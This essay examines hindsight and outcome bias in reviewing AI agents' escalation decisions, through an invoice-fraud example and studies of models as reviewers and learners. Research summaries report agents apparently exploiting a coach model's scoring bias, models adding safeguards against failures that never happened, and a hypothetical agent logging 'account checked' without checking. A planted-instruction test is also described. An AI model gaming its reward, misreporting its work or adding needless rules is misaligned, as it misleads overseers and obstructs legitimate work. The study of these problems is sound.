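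The agents in this model never act on a guess, so they never face a choice like paying without asking. But the threshold formula can include the model's cost of waiting. Suppose the $20 call also delays a question from another agent, at a cost of $15 an hour. If the manager can take one question every hour, the delay is one hour, so the call costs $35 in total and the threshold rises to 1.75%. If she is available only one hour in four, the average delay is four hours, so the call costs $80 and the threshold is 4%. At a 2% risk of fraud, the agent should therefore ask if the manager is available every hour, but pay without asking if she is available only one hour in four.

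A reviewer therefore needs to know how busy the manager was, as well as how suspicious the e-mail looked. Both facts predate the outcome, so using them does not introduce hindsight. But after a theft, people tend to say that the manager could surely have found two minutes for a call, and forget the other questions the manager could have spent those two minutes on.

### Moral luck

All these calculations use a result as evidence of something else, such as the agent's carelessness. Some philosophers think that results also matter to blame in their own right. Suppose two people drive home equally drunk along the same road, and one of them kills a child who runs out in front of the car. Most people blame that driver more than the other. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, because the drivers differ only in something neither controlled. On one view, the extra blame is proper because that driver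 has killed someone. Critics reply that people deserve blame only for what they can control, so the two drivers are equally guilty.

Part of the difference in blame may come from what people infer about the drivers' conduct. They seldom know how drunk a driver was or how closely he was watching the road, and a death makes the worse possibilities more likely. Testing the moral-luck view itself requires imagining a complete record that shows both drivers behaved identically. Some people will still blame the first driver more. The informativeness principle cannot show that they are wrong, because it concerns what a result reveals about conduct, not what a person owes for causing it.

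Of the three questions a review can ask, the moral-luck view is relevant to who should bear the loss. The driver who killed the child owes her family something that the other driver does not. Similarly, if a company's agent sends a supplier's money to a thief, the company may owe the supplier an apology and a second payment. It would owe neither if the agent had been just as careless but happened to pay the right account. The view does not make either driver's decision to drive drunk sounder than the other's, and it gives no reason to let the lucky driver keep his licence, since his next drive is just as dangerous.

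Even if moral luck exists, it therefore cannot justify the grades in Baron and Hershey's experiment with the heart operation. The students were grading the quality of the physician's thinking, which was finished before the patient died.

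## Tests of language models as reviewers and as agents

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of agent runs, far more than people could read. A company that wants to review its agents' decisions on a similar scale will probably need language models as reviewers, and those models may share the biases of the people whose writing they learned from. Agents face a related problem because they learn from results, both when developers train them and when they take notes on their own work.

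### Models that already know the outcome

In *Exploring the Psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2024), Guilherme Almeida and colleagues repeated a study of hindsight and legal responsibility on language models. According to Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026), the models showed much larger effects than people had. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

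In a more recent test, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Models estimated the probability of each outcome under several conditions, in a new session each time so that they could not consult their earlier answers. In the foresight condition, the model was given only the situation. In one hindsight condition, it was also told that the outcome had happened, then instructed to set this aside and predict "from the situation alone". Another condition asked the same question without that instruction.

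Fischhoff's students rated an outcome about 9 points more likely once they knew it had happened, even when they tried to ignore it. Jhang looked for a similar rise in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning settings. When the models were told to ignore the outcome, their estimates were slightly lower than when they didn't know it. Gemini's estimates were lower by an average of 1.9 points at the low setting and 4.0 points at the high one.

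It is unclear why the estimates fell. Jhang mentions that these public test items may have been in the models' training data, that the retrospective wording may have had an effect, and that the foresight estimates were themselves noisy. The models may also have overcorrected. Dropping the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.93 points, so it had a real effect on that model, whereas warnings have had little effect on people. For Gemini at the high setting, dropping it raised the estimates by only 0.85 points and left them about 3 points below the foresight estimates, so the instruction explains little of the fall in that case.

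If a reviewer model underestimates how risky a payment looked at the time, it will excuse an agent that should have asked first, even after a theft.

The results also depended on the form of the answer. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Gemini's average at the high setting went from 4.0 points below foresight to 0.5 points above it. But asking for five estimates made another model, gpt-oss-120b, worse at a simpler task. After learning that an outcome had happened, that model gave it a probability 10.7 points further from 100% with five estimates than with one.

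This is a single preprint about everyday events, and its tests didn't cover decisions about who was liable or whether a fact was important enough to report. It measured only probability estimates, so it can't show whether these models are prone to outcome bias. A shift of 2 points is small for an everyday event but large for an invoice, where the escalation threshold may be 0.5% or 1%.

Other work gives less reason for confidence. Jhang cites *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), which reports limits on how well models can forecast events that happened before their training data ends as though they did not know the result. In *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (2026), Misaki Matsuura and colleagues studied clinical timelines, which set out what happened to a patient and when. Models' judgments shifted when they could see the complete timeline, and Jhang describes the shift as consistent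 with hindsight.

Part of such a shift may be reasonable, since a later test can reveal an illness that the patient already had. But a doctor who had only the earlier entries could not have used that test, and a reviewer judging the doctor must ignore it. An agent's log is also a timeline, so a model that reads all of it reads entries from after the decision as well as before.

### Lessons that agents write for themselves

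Some agents write a short lesson after each task and read it at the start of later sessions. The lesson is the agent's review of its own decision, written just after it learns the result, and it serves as advice for later work. If the result was due to luck, the advice may be wrong.

Nakayashiki's test used 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. For each task, an agent could use either of two tools that cost the same, and a log showed how often each had worked. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only to 83.8%, so that tool would still be the right choice.

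The previous run in each task was scripted. The agent used either the better tool or the worse one, and Nakayashiki assigned a success or a failure, so the result reflected chance and not the quality of the choice. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A new session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one note, and named the tool it would use next. Eleven models gave a total of 90,084 answers.

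After the better tool failed by chance, models with a lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of the next runs, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note instead. The log was the same in both cases, and the lesson contained no new observation about either tool. When the lesson was written after a success of the better tool, the rate was also 0.4%, even though the model knew that the latest run had failed.

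The lesson had this effect only when combined with news of the failure. When models read the same lesson after the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool in 0.2% of runs. Nakayashiki did not test a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect may come from mentioning the failure twice.

The 11.6% also overstates the number of clear mistakes. Half the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson raised choices of the worse tool by about 4 points in those logs and by about 18 points in the others. A model that doesn't know whether failures are independent might reasonably suspect that the better tool has just broken, although the lesson gives it no extra reason to think so.

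Lucky successes had almost no effect on the models' choices. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with their own lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. This seems to contradict the research on near misses, in which people treated a lucky escape much like a success, but these models could see hundreds of earlier runs showing that the other tool was better. An invoice agent that skips a telephone call without harm usually has no such record, so the result gives little assurance that it would not treat the lucky outcome as a reason to skip the call again.

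The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a failure, whether they had their own lesson or an irrelevant note. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of about 5 and 3 points, which did not pass the strictest of Nakayashiki's statistical tests. The other six models account for most of the average effect. The table shows how often these six chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance, and includes results for two changes to the instructions for writing lessons.

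| Model | Own lesson | Own lesson, with a note on decision quality | Own lesson, same instruction after success and failure | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
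| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| All eleven models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The note on decision quality included instructions to judge the choice by what the agent knew beforehand. It also stated that a single outcome does not show whether a decision was right, and that the lesson should include a recommended change only if the decision was unsound. A fair human reviewer should follow similar rules. The note clearly helped Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not the other three models.

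The other change was more effective on average. ReasoningBank normally gives the model different instructions after successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent that next time, which presupposes that something was wrong with the run. Nakayashiki replaced both versions with one neutral instruction that also let the model state that nothing needed to change. Because this altered two things at once, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

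*Phantom Guardrails* (2026), which Nakayashiki cites, reports a similar problem with models that propose changes to the software around an agent. The models added safeguards against failures that had never happened, in some cases when their instructions assumed that a failure had occurred. A manager who opens a review only after a loss, and asks what the agent should have done differently, encourages the reviewer to find fault in much the same way.

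The lessons Nakayashiki prints often look harmless. Some told the agent to switch to the other tool if an error occurred during a run, but the next session then started with the other tool, before any error had occurred. In the same way, a lesson such as "phone the supplier if a payment is rejected" could become a habit of phoning before every payment.

A company might also miss the problem if it tests only whether an agent obeys a planted instruction. Nakayashiki planted a note that ordered the agent to use the worse tool without giving reasons. Kimi K3 never obeyed it, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers, but both were misled by their own lessons. Resistance to a bare instruction is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist a bad lesson that comes with reasons.

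All these results come from one study of invented tasks, in which each model read a single lesson and chose between two tools, with no option to ask a person. The failures were also uninformative, so the experiment can't show whether the two changes would stop an agent from learning that a tool had broken. For an invoice agent with only a few past payments to learn from, a theft could be useful evidence, and a note to disregard single outcomes might make the agent too slow to change.

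### Choices scored against expected cost

A score for whether an agent asks at the right times must not depend on luck. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose threshold formula appeared earlier, built such a score from records of real human decisions. Their main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

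A model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or refer the case to a person. It usually also received a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. If a wrong action is four times as bad as referring the case, the model should act only when its prediction has at least a 75% chance of being right. The researchers marked each choice against that rule, so acting on a prediction with a 60% chance of being right counted as a mistake even if the prediction turned out to be correct.

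The researchers tested eight models from four families, including GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. Before giving the models any costs, they estimated each one's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it referred half of its cases. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was above 100%, which suggests that they would refer most cases even if they were sure to be right. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one (81% against 56%), while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious than the smaller one.

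The formula can also give the cost ratio that would justify a given threshold. GPT-5-mini behaved as if a mistake cost about twice as much as a question, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost about eleven times as much. Neither ratio is wrong in general, because the right one depends on the company. For the invoice agent, whose threshold was 99%, both models would too often pay without asking. A company that replaced one model with another could change how often its agent asks without changing the agent's instructions.

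Models can also misjudge how accurate they are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it still asked when they removed the hint. In 201 of 304 comparisons (66%), the model acted as if it were more accurate than it was. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low for some of the loan cases and 27 points too high for some of the Wikipedia comments.

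Overconfidence and a low confidence threshold for acting without asking are separate faults. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy but still asked many questions, because its threshold was extremely high. A reviewer who counted its questions would wrongly conclude that it gave low estimates of its own accuracy.

The researchers then tried to improve two of the models by telling them that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, by giving them more room to reason before answering, or by doing both.

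| Model | No change | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

*Share of choices that matched the cost rule.*

For Qwen, neither change helped much without the other. More reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it less likely to ask. Stating the costs gave it the information needed to set a threshold, and the extra reasoning apparently let it use that information.

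Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, worked better still. The examples showed Qwen how to take the accuracy from the hint, work out the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. Afterwards Qwen chose correctly at least 98% of the time on every main task, including film ratings, which the researchers had left out of the training. In these tests, a wrong action cost 2 to 50 times as much as asking.

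When the researchers removed the hint, however, accuracy on the hotel and loan tasks fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Where the penalty for a mistake was 4 times that for a question, so that the exact figure mattered most, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right. An invoice agent with the same training would need a reliable figure for how often new bank details are false, which many companies do not have.

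These tasks are simpler than most work that agents do. Each had two possible answers, the penalties were fixed, and the researchers had enough past cases to calculate how predictable each type was. The models are also older than the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models in Jhang's and Nakayashiki's studies, which may have different thresholds, but the method would work for those models. The method also counts a needless question as a mistake, whereas a record of losses would show only failures to ask.

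### What an outcome reward teaches an agent

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries a task many times and the actions that earn higher rewards become more likely. An *outcome reward* scores only the final result, so an agent that succeeds without asking earns the same reward whether it had good reason to be confident or was lucky.

Suppose a developer trains the invoice agent on payments with new bank details, 2% of which are false. The reward is −$20 for a call and −$2,000 for a payment to a thief. Calling costs $20 each time and paying without a call costs $40 on average, so the agent should call. But in 98 of every 100 payments, an attempt that skips the call gets the better reward.

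The rare thefts can correct this if training gives them enough weight, but some common methods do not. Many developers compare several attempts at the same task, then adjust each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for training agents, uses this calculation on groups of eight attempts. The table shows the results for the invoice agent when it makes the call in half of its attempts.

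| Payment | Reward for calling | Reward for not calling | Adjusted reward for calling | Adjusted reward for not calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine details (98 in 100) | −$20 | $0 | −1 | +1 |
| False details (2 in 100) | −$20 | −$2,000 | +1 | −1 |

The adjustment has removed the difference between wasting $20 and losing $2,000. Training pushes the agent away from calling 98 times for every two times it pushes it towards calling, and every push is equally strong, so the agent learns not to call. If the developer subtracted the average without dividing, the pushes away from calling would total 980 and those towards it 1,980, and the agent would learn to call.

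Peng and colleagues do not have this problem, because their outcome reward for a software repair is pass or fail. The supplier example shows that a developer can give every result its correct cost and still train an agent to rely on luck. Leaving out the cost of calls would also be a mistake, because an agent rewarded only for getting the money to the supplier would learn to call about everything.

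### Scoring the way the work was done

A *process reward* scores how an agent worked instead of the final result. Peng and colleagues added one to *Orchard* because their outcome reward could not distinguish a robust repair from a lucky one. An agent that ignored a failed check and submitted its work anyway got full marks if the work happened to pass the final tests, while a careful attempt that narrowly failed them got nothing.

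The process reward comes from another language model, which reads the agent's commands, their results and its final repair. This judge gives seven scores between 0 and 1. One is for the repair itself and counts for 15% of the total. The other six measure how well the agent checked its own work, for example whether it wrote a test that reproduced the fault. The judge must not lower a score merely because an error message appears in the record, since errors are normal during exploration, but it should lower the score if the agent ignored or misreported the error.

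In the invoice example, a judge following that rule would mark an agent down for noticing the new bank details and paying without considering them, but not because the payment went astray. However, when a correct repair is available, the original judge sees it and the names of the official tests. It is supposed to use them only to assess the agent's own tests, but it could also use them to infer whether the agent's repair succeeded.

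Orchard's model solved 61.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software faults, before reinforcement learning and 69.7% after training with the process reward. But an outcome reward combined with guidance from a stronger model reached 69.3%, so the process reward had little advantage by this measure. The benchmark may understate the benefit of the process reward, because it counts a lucky repair as a success. The judge's scores also rose during training, which could be because the agent was checking its work better or because it had learned to do what the judge scored highly.

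In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) trained teams of three agents on data analysis, with another model as a coach that scored each action from 0 to 10. The coach tended to give higher scores on tasks where the agents predicted a number than on tasks where they chose a category. Performance on the number tasks held up as training continued. On the category tasks, the success rate rose from 43.8% to 56.2% and then fell back to where it had started. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned to exploit the coach's tendency to score number tasks higher. They tested only four category tasks, though, so the fall may have been due to chance.

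An agent could also learn to ask needless questions if it is trained on scores from a judge model that favors actions that look careful. The students in Baron and Hershey's study showed a similar preference when they gave physicians more credit for ordering a useless X-ray than for skipping it. Li and colleagues also let their coach see what each action produced, such as an error message, before scoring the action. This helped the coach identify which agent had caused a failure, but it also meant that hindsight could affect the process score.

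Developers can sometimes train a model to judge individual steps without labelling those steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to read a solution, mark each step as right or wrong, and then decide whether the final result was correct. The reward depended only on the final verdict, but the step marks also improved, because finding the mistake is usually the best way to tell that an answer is wrong. On a test of finding errors in mathematics, one small model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

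Fan and colleagues also worked out when this should stop working. In simplified form, their result is:

what the judge's reasoning reveals about the steps ≥ difficulty of the verdict − the judge's remaining error − uncertainty about the result once the steps are known

The last term is close to zero in mathematics, where an answer is nearly always right if every step is, but it is large for decisions about whether to ask. Suppose the careful and careless invoice agents from the earlier example, which pay at risks of 0.5% and 5%, are equally common. Knowing which of them made a payment removes only about 9% of the uncertainty about whether the money arrived. A judge trained on such results could do almost as well as possible without looking at the decision.

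Their experiments on agents are consistent with this. The same small model's success at finding the first mistake in an agent's work rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Agent tasks differ from mathematics in other ways, so the weaker link between steps and results may not be the only reason for the small gain.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

Judging work before its consequences are known can also lead to errors. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS, 2025), evaluators see simulated consequences of a model's answer before giving feedback on it. This feedback improved training more than immediate feedback did.

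Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. A customer who rates the conversation straight away will be pleased and rate it highly, and training on that rating will teach the assistant to make more such claims. A customer who rates it after the television arrives and the feature turns out to be missing will give a low rating. The low rating is deserved, because the assistant knew, or could have found out, that the claim was false.

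This is consistent with Holmström's principle. The consequences add information because the customer could not see how good the advice was when the assistant gave it. A reviewer with a full log of an invoice payment has less to learn from the consequences, but an agent that wrote "account checked" without checking anything could still mislead the reviewer. Showing the reviewer what happens if that entry is false could reveal that the agent made no check.

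Feedback based on many simulated outcomes would also depend much less on luck than feedback based on the one real outcome. A company sees only one outcome for each payment, but it could simulate a thousand and show the reviewer how often the money goes to the wrong recipient and what the calls would have cost. The feedback would still depend on the fraud rate in the simulation, and if the company takes that rate from the few cases it remembers best, hindsight will still affect the feedback.

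## Ways to review a past decision not to escalate

Reviewers who try to disregard an outcome mostly fail. Kamin and Rachlinski's warning to mock jurors hardly changed their verdicts, and group discussion has not reduced hindsight bias in experiments. A note telling language models to judge the decision and not the result helped some models but not others. Changing what reviewers see, or what they have to write down, has worked better, although each of these remedies has failed in some cases.

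### Experts who did not know about the lawsuit

The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewer. Richard Semelka, a radiologist at the University of North Carolina, tried this with a CT scan from a malpractice claim that had already settled. Four paid expert witnesses had treated certain findings on the scan as ones a competent radiologist should have made, chiefly a widening of about 1 millimetre that pointed to an injured spine. Semelka had 31 radiologists read the same scan without telling them about the patient's fate or the lawsuit (Semelka, Ryan and colleagues, 2010, *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*). They had eight years' experience on average (Health Imaging, *AJR*). Each received six scans, and Semelka included the other five to hide the disputed one (AuntMinnie, *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony*).

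None of the 31 blinded reviewers reported the widening, according to Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice*. But 19 of them saw a less relevant fracture that the original radiologist had missed, so blinded reviewers can still find errors.

A single scan cannot show how much blinding changes judgments in general. The paid experts may have noticed the widening because later scans had confirmed the injury, but they may also have been better radiologists or had a financial reason to find fault. Mixing scans is still worth copying, because a reviewer who receives a single file will guess that something went wrong, even if nobody mentions it.

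### Fault first, harm later

Courts can hide part of the outcome by splitting a trial, so that jurors decide on fault before they hear how bad the harm was. In The Jury Expert, Matt Groebe described two tests of this that used a version of the Duluth drawbridge case. As in the original, some students in the first test decided before any flood, and others judged the city as jurors after one. In this version, the first group acted as council members.

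| Group | Share who required the operator or held the city liable |
|---|---|
| Council members, before any flood | 41% |
| Jurors in a split trial | 54% |
| Jurors in a single trial | 95% |

Splitting the trial removed about three-quarters of the gap between the council members and the jurors in a single trial. The remaining 13-point gap was not statistically significant, and Groebe concluded that splitting essentially eliminates hindsight bias. That conclusion is too strong, because the article does not report how many students took part, and a small experiment could easily miss a real gap of that size.

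The three groups' estimates of the chance of a flood did not differ significantly either. The details of the damage therefore seem to have made jurors harsher without making the flood look more likely, which is closer to outcome bias than to hindsight bias.

Jurors in a split trial still know that something bad happened, and they can imagine how severe the damage was. In Groebe's second experiment, all the jurors read the same split trial. Some also read about a minor flood and then wrote down the most likely damage to the bakery, while others read about a disastrous flood in Nashville and wrote down the most severe damage. In the first group, 52% found the city liable, compared with 76% in the second.

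Splitting also has side effects at the later stage. Greene (2021), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, describes experiments in which the severity of an injury affected mock jurors' decisions on fault, and the defendant's bad conduct affected how much compensation they awarded. A split trial can keep the injury out of the decision on fault, but jurors have already heard about the conduct by the time they decide compensation. Wissler, Rector and Saks (2001), in *The Impact of Jury Instructions*, found that splitting did not reduce the effect of conduct on compensation, but that specific instructions did, such as telling jurors not to raise the award to punish carelessness. In *Compensating Plaintiffs and Punishing Defendants*, deciding compensation and punishment separately unexpectedly increased the punishment.

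A company could avoid this by having one reviewer judge the invoice agent's decision and someone else decide who bears the loss.

### Other endings and other victims

Reviewers who already know the outcome can still work through how things might have gone otherwise. Roese and Vohs conclude that considering other causal explanations can reduce hindsight bias. People seem to need to produce the alternatives themselves, since Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors, who only had to think about them, showed no improvement. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that listing a few alternatives reduced the bias but listing many increased it, probably because people who struggle to think of more alternatives conclude that the outcome was hard to avoid.

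The most relevant test is *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, 1997), in which 157 American state judges evaluated an auditor whose client later got into financial trouble. Judges who knew about the trouble rated the auditor's decision worse than judges who did not. Having judges think about other outcomes did not correct this. Other judges listed the people who would have suffered if the auditor had made the opposite decision and been wrong, such as the employees and shareholders of a healthy company after a mistaken warning that it may fail. Their ratings were essentially the same as those of judges who did not know the outcome.

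The judges did not estimate probabilities, so the exercise may have made them more sympathetic to the auditor without helping them judge the risk more accurately. Greater sympathy would still help counter outcome bias, but it could also lead judges to excuse a careless auditor.

*Strategi Mitigasi Bias Hindsight Evaluator dalam Keputusan Auditor Independen* (Narsa, 2010) tested both exercises on 128 Indonesian law students in four groups of 32. The students used a ten-point scale to rate an auditor's decisions about a toy manufacturer that later faced bankruptcy proceedings. Narsa reports that both exercises brought the ratings close to those of students who knew no outcome. With only 32 students per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate remaining bias. Narsa gave the students the alternative outcomes and asked them to rate how likely each was, so the experiment did not test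 whether people can think of alternatives unaided.

Anderson and colleagues suspected that thinking about other outcomes failed because judges reason backwards from known events every day and are unwilling to consider hypothetical ones. But 杜 and 林, in *法官對審計品質之評估*, found that work experience reduced hindsight bias among Taiwanese judges assessing auditors. In the study of negligence summarized by Palo Alto University, judges who knew the outcome found harm in general no more foreseeable than judges who did not know it. The researchers suggest that their materials, which described several possible events, may have prompted the judges to consider alternatives.

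In the invoice example, a reviewer who knows about the theft could write down two innocent reasons for the new bank details, then list who would have suffered if the agent had delayed a genuine payment. If companies do this only after losses, reviews will become more lenient but no more accurate. After a payment that ended well, the reviewer should write down how the money could have gone to a thief. None of these experiments tested that second exercise.

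### Rules that leave nothing to estimate

A rule fixed in advance can protect a verdict from hindsight bias even when the reviewer's probability estimate is biased. The judges who ruled on police searches gave a higher probability of finding evidence when they knew that a search had found some, but this knowledge hardly affected their rulings.

The 10% rule in the Duluth experiment did not protect the city, because the students still had to estimate the chance of a flood after learning that one had happened. The invoice agent's 1% threshold has the same weakness. A rule based on facts that a reviewer can look up would be more useful, for example "phone the supplier, on the number already on file, about any change of bank above $5,000".

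Like any fixed rule, this one will misjudge some cases. It also helps only if it existed before the payment, because a rule written after a theft is shaped by hindsight.

### How the outcome gets back into the file

Hiding the outcome from a reviewer is of little use if the file reveals it in other ways. An employee who assembles the file after a theft will probably pick out the suspicious details, as the SEC did with SolarWinds' chat messages, and that selection can influence the reviewer even if the file never mentions the theft. A replay of an agent's log that leads neatly to the loss might also increase hindsight bias, as Roese and Vohs warn that new tools for visualizing data could.

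Medical benchmarks show how difficult it is to remove an outcome from a written record. Researchers test AI models on diagnosis using cases rewritten from old hospital records, often discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) compared different texts about the same 1,053 emergency patients. Four language models read each text and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

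| Text the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Record made on arrival, plus earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary in the style of a benchmark | 39.7% |
| Patient history from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

A filter had already rejected summaries that stated the diagnosis. Deleting the remaining diagnosis terms from all the texts lowered every score but left the gap between the first two rows at about 15 points. Other words still hinted at the diagnosis, such as "melena", the black stools that bleeding in the gut can cause. A doctor might have heard about this symptom when the patient arrived, or might have thought it worth recording only after finding the bleeding.

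The gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival records lacked a full account of the patient's current illness, which a doctor could have obtained by asking. Zhu and colleagues found a somewhat smaller gap of 11 points when they repeated the test on other patients under a rule they had fixed beforehand. They used fairly small models that anyone can download, and larger models might gain more or less from the same clues.

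Benchmark designers have worried more about the diagnosis leaking through simulated test results than through the wording of the case. When a model orders a test that the patient never had, a simulator generates the result, and it has often been given the diagnosis. Giving the simulators the diagnosis made their laboratory results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing. The leak through the wording was less obvious but much larger.

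Removing the word "fraud" from an invoice file probably doesn't hide the outcome from a reviewer, because the remaining wording can still reveal it. A summary written after a theft might call the e-mail an "unverified request", while one written after a successful payment might call it an "account update". Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the review. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, six AI agents all scored higher with texts that hinted at the outcome, but their ranking barely changed. A company might therefore tolerate some leakage when comparing agents, but not when checking a risk against a 1% threshold.

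The training data of a language model used as a reviewer may also include the outcome. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of economic data, such as those available in late 2008, and asked them to form hypotheses about where markets would go. Only some snapshots included the date. In all six 2026 models, adding the date made the answers more pessimistic for crisis months than for calm years. When Jia put a false date on real data, the pessimism followed the false date. The effect did not appear in the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it.

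The models had not necessarily memorized the exact result, but they had learned what kind of period it was. The outcome of a private payment is unlikely to be in any model's training data, but the payment date might lead a model to recall a well-known wave of fraud. If a model reviewed SolarWinds' decisions of June 2020, its training data would almost certainly include the attack announced that December. Telling a model to ignore this information may not be enough. According to Jia, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found a 52% performance gap between models told to ignore information and models that did not have it.

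Removing the date can hide relevant information, because an invoice that arrives just before a holiday may deserve a different response. The company could instead use a model whose training data ends before the decision. In Jia's tests, models' working knowledge stopped as much as eight months before the date their developers gave. This gap helps with blinding because it makes the model less likely to know what happened after the decision. But a company that used events from those eight months to check whether knowledge of later events leaks into the model's reviews could find no leaks and wrongly conclude that the model does not use hindsight.

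### What asking would have produced

A reviewer who says that an agent should have asked is comparing what happened with what would have happened if it had asked, which nobody saw. That outcome is usually harder to predict than in the invoice example, where a call would probably have exposed the false account. Even in that example, the manager might have been away, or might have dialled a number from the thief's e-mail.

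Other cases are less clear. If someone had told SolarWinds' chief executive about the two linked incidents, he might have ordered a search that found the attackers, or he might have filed the report away. Asking for approval can also hide information, because when a manager rejects an agent's proposed purchase, nobody learns whether it would have been a good one.

A comparison group can supply some of the missing information. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an August 2024 experiment at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. The company randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled some routine chats, and 345 others to handle all their chats themselves. For the routine chats, introducing the agent cut the average duration by 16.8% and lowered customers' ratings by 0.41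 points on a five-point scale. It had no significant effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. Because the assignment was random, these differences are good evidence of the new arrangement's effects.

The researchers then asked how well it worked when a person took over from the AI. They sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by what had happened and matched each with a similar chat that a person had handled from the start.

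| What happened in the chat | Share of chats | Difference in rating | Difference in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −0.86 | Not significant |

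The comparison shows how the chats in the last row differed from ones that a person handled throughout. It does not show what would have happened if a worker had taken over halfway, so it cannot establish that the agent should have handed over more of them. Alibaba did not choose at random which chats to escalate. Customers who became frustrated with the agent may have been more impatient from the start, and matching on the recorded characteristics of the customer, chat and worker cannot fully correct for that. Wang and colleagues think earlier intervention helps because workers who step in early put more effort into the chat. This is plausible, but workers may also have stepped in early when they saw a problem they could solve.

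The last row also shows how a review can miss a downside of not escalating. If Alibaba had looked only at repeat contacts, the chats nobody escalated would have looked as good as those that people handled. The difference showed up in the ratings, which customers gave for only 17% of chats in the experiment.

To learn what asking achieves, a company would have to ask about some payments at random. It could randomly select from the payments that the invoice agent had decided to make without a call, and have a person phone the supplier before the money goes out. The calls would show how often the agent's decisions not to ask would have sent money to a thief, without waiting for losses. The test would need a fairly large number of calls. If the true risk were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance that 300 calls found no fraud, and they would cost $6,000 at $20 each.

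### A review of the invoice payments

The company could combine these remedies into a single procedure. The studies above tested parts of it in other settings, but not the whole.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Save the record as it stands when the agent decides | The medical audit shows that later text can reveal outcomes. Applying this to invoices is an inference. |
| Choose decisions at random, including those that ended well | This follows from the arithmetic of rare losses. No experiment above tested it in a review. |
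| Have a blinded reviewer state the risk and costs | The radiology study and split-trial experiments support blinding. Stating the costs is an inference. |
| Compare the risk with the threshold | DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved the rule for accurate estimates and tested it on models. Its use in reviews is an inference. |
| Reveal the outcome | Outcomes can add evidence in theory. Revealing them at this point is an inference. |
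| Use many outcomes together to correct the estimates | This is ordinary statistics, not tested here on decisions to escalate. |

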